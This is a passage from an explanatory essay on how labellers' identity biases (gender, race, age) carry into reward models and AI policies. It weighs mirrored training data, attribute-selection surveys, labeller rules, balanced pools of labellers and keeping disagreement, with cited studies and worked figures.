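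Mirroring can preserve the labellers' leaning in another form, however. If the teacher was the woman in every original case, the teacher is now chosen 61 per cent of the time whichever gender the text gives, and the reward model learns a preference for teachers. Assigning occupations at random in the original cases prevents this. In ordinary data, where nurses are usually women and builders usually men, mirroring would turn part of a preference for women into a preference for nurses, which would disadvantage female builders.

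On the prompt route, each version of the workplace case also receives the other's labels. With equal numbers of labels on each, both shares become 55 per cent, the average of 62 and 48. The policy at $b = 0.1$ then recommends the programme 88 per cent of the time, regardless of who suffers.

The right share may not be 55 per cent. If labellers judged the harm properly when it fell on women and took it too lightly when it fell on men, the right share is 48 per cent, and the policy should recommend the programme 31 per cent of the time. If they were overprotective of women, the right share is 62 per cent. Mirroring makes the treatment of men and women equal, but the average, and therefore how much harm the policy accepts, also depends on which cases happened to be in the dataset. If three-quarters of the labels concern harm to men, both versions get a share of 58.5 per cent, and the policy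 recommends the programme 97 per cent of the time.

Mirrored copies need no new labels, which makes them the cheapest remedy that acts on the whole dataset. A language model can write the swaps, and people can check a sample for stray pronouns. But the labels on the copies are judgements that nobody made. Swapping the sexes in a case about pregnancy produces nonsense, and swapping a child with an 80-year-old produces a label that most people would reject, so mirroring suits only attributes that should make no difference to the decision.

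A similar method has shown encouraging results. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop four reward models from overvaluing five stylistic features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite losing answers to exaggerate one feature, kept the original winners as winners, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. After this training, the models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 32.5 per cent of test comparisons, down from 39.4 per cent. The average difference between how often the models and the judges favoured the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

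The training overcorrected for lists and flattery because the models had not been overvaluing those features. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The exaggerated feature always loses in these pairs, so the model learns to score it lower. In mirrored copies each identity wins as often as it loses, which should train the model to ignore identity, with less risk of overcorrection. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested style, not the identity of people who suffer harm.

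### Asking first which attributes may count

In another approach, one group of people first decides which facts about a person should be allowed to influence the decision. Labellers then compare cases that differ only in those facts.

Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which patient attributes were acceptable and unacceptable for deciding who should receive a kidney. They set aside attributes that the existing kidney system already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept only categories that more people accepted than rejected. From these, they took the three that people mentioned most often, which were age, health behaviour and general health. Giving each attribute two values, such as 30 or 70 years old, produced eight possible patients and 28 pairs. In the next stage, 289 people each judged all 28 pairs. The patients were described only by these three attributes, so no answer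 could depend directly on a patient's race or gender.

The researchers' own judgement partly determined which attributes were kept. More participants accepted than rejected dependants, criminal record and contribution to society as attributes, but the researchers dropped all three because far fewer people had mentioned them. Participants also had to name attributes from memory, and the researchers point out that some who never mentioned criminal records might have accepted them if asked.

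In a further simulation, Freedman and colleagues replaced the eight scores with almost identical ones, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the same order. Nearly the same patients received kidneys. When scores only break ties, their order determines who benefits, so a slight identity effect that reverses two patients does as much harm as a large one.

Later work suggests that people's opinions about gender and race are clear enough for the first stage. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people, and almost all said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count, without being asked specifically about those attributes. Most accepted age, but five worried about discrimination against older patients. Many accepted dependants, though some cared only whether a patient had any and others only about young children. A majority vote on dependants would therefore hide disagreement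 about what the attribute means, as well as about whether it should count. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview.

The comparisons in the second stage are less stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which patients and facts appeared. Participants almost never changed their answers to easy questions, but on contested ones they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the larger of the two experiments, only 5 of 52 people were consistent on all six repeated questions.

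Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on each person's answers made more mistakes for unstable participants than for stable ones, by 16 percentage points with one method. For participants who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent priorities, errors usually grew over time after training. These figures may understate the problem in an ordinary labelling project, because the researchers analysed only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and finished at least three sessions.

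Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each participant gave to each patient, and found that answers to contested questions were least stable when the two patients' estimated priorities were nearly equal. An irrelevant cue can also tip a decision most easily in these close cases, so they are worth checking most carefully for leftover proxies and repeating with the same person.

The two stages close both routes for the attributes on the page, but only in narrow decisions that fit a short list of facts. A person asking an AI system for advice writes freely and may mention a patient's name, job and grandchildren. For such requests, the first stage is still useful for deciding which attributes to mirror.

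### Written rules for labellers

An instruction such as "ignore the gender of the people affected" adds one line to the guidelines and requires some training. It should work best on the response route, where labellers can see that gender differs between the drafts. They also need a tie option for drafts that differ only in gender, because following the instruction leaves them no basis for choosing.

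Instructing labellers to correct for identity effects may not help much, because they may not notice the influence. In the lifeboat experiment, 92 per cent of participants said a different race would not have changed their answer. Asking labellers to reconsider may not help much either. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants saw a window asking them to confirm each choice. On every repeated question, including the contested ones, they went back to change their choice less than 2 per cent of the time.

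If a rule halved the workplace effect, the shares would become 58.5 and 51.5 per cent. The policy at $b = 0.1$ would then recommend the programme 97 per cent of the time when men suffer and 65 per cent when women do. The gap in behaviour would fall from 68 percentage points to 32, which would still be a large bias.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Every participant received definitions of the qualities, yet people disagreed about the same answer 85.3 per cent of the time. Agreement on toxicity within groups such as women or conservatives was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Definitions are looser than rules about what to ignore,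 so these results don't show that such rules fail, but they are a reason not to assume that labellers read an instruction in the same way.

### Balanced pools of labellers

In the same experiment, the choice of labellers affected the trained models. Male participants rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than female participants did. Ali and colleagues then trained copies of seven language models, some on women's ratings and some on men's, with equal numbers of ratings from each. The models trained on women's ratings produced text that was 0.035 less toxic on the researchers' scale.

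Developers can't tell from a group's average ratings how a model trained on those ratings will behave. Black and conservative participants gave higher scores for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants, but the models trained on their ratings were slightly less emotionally aware. This is likely because training compared answers with one another, so a group's tendency to give higher scores overall cancelled out and only its ranking of the answers mattered.

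Balancing a pool of labelers keeps one group from dominating by chance, but it doesn't make the labels impartial. In the workplace experiment, women were a minority of the sample and accounted for most of the gap, so an even balance would have widened it. In other cases, balancing makes opposite effects cancel out while each group still judges by identity. Balanced recruitment is a good way to find out what a population thinks, but it doesn't reliably reduce identity effects.

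### Keeping disagreement

Keeping only the majority's choice exaggerates the labellers' leaning, so it can enlarge an identity effect. In the workplace case, if each labeller has a 62 per cent chance of recommending the programme in one version and a 48 per cent chance in the other, the majority of five labellers has a 72 per cent chance of recommending it in the first and a 46 per cent chance in the second. The gap between the versions grows from 14 points to 25, and at $b = 0.1$ the gap in the policy's behaviour grows from 68 points to 82.

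Keeping all the votes costs nothing more, since the developer has already paid for them. It doesn't make the bias worse, but it doesn't reduce the 14 points either.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of combining the ratings, using the same seven language models and measuring how far toxicity fell after training.

| What the training data kept | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
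| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because the 1,761 answers had about three ratings each. People agreed completely on only about 15 per cent of the answers, so the unanimous set was tiny and its poor result is weak evidence about consensus. The fairest comparison is between the average rating and one person's rating, because both leave one label per answer. Averaging did much better, which suggests that the extra opinions help even when the amount of training data stays the same, although some of that gain will be ordinary noise reduction.

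Finer scales helped too. Five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. The two-point scale left out neutral answers, much as some developers drop ties, so it also had less data.

All these results concern toxicity, which an AI model (GPT-4o-mini) scored, agreeing with human experts 85 per cent of the time. The aim there is to reduce toxicity, but trade-off decisions have no such agreed direction. Keeping every vote would preserve a minority's objection, but it would equally preserve a prejudice that most labellers share.

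### Overriding the labellers

An objection to adding mirrored copies and deleting details is that developers ask people for their judgement and then keep part of it from affecting the model. If labellers would rather save women, training the model to be indifferent to gender replaces their view with the developer's.

The objection is weak for gender, because most people reject the preference. Nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted gender ignored under either wording, and the people interviewed about kidneys said much the same. Freedman and colleagues point out more generally that people have biases they consider improper and would want an artificial decision-maker to avoid. Correcting the labels follows what these people say they believe rather than what they choose when a question forces them to pick.

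The objection is strong for age, because many people still choose to save the child when they can give an impartial answer. Mirroring every case about age would teach the model a position that many labellers reject on reflection.

A tie option lets labellers decide whether identity should matter, so someone who believes in saving women first can still say so, whereas mirrored copies reverse that person's label without asking. Whether this is acceptable depends on whose standard the developer has adopted. Rewriting the labels would break any promise to treat them as a representative public's decision, but correcting a known distortion is good practice if the labels are only evidence about how people judge.

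Asking labellers first which attributes may count gives developers a defensible way to choose which ones to mirror. If labellers overwhelmingly reject an attribute, as they do race and gender, developers can mirror it and say that they are holding people to their own principle. If labellers mostly accept it, as they do age, the labels should stay unchanged. Dependants and pregnancy fall in between, so developers have to decide whether to mirror them. They should publish that decision along with the original labels so that people who disagree can see what changed.
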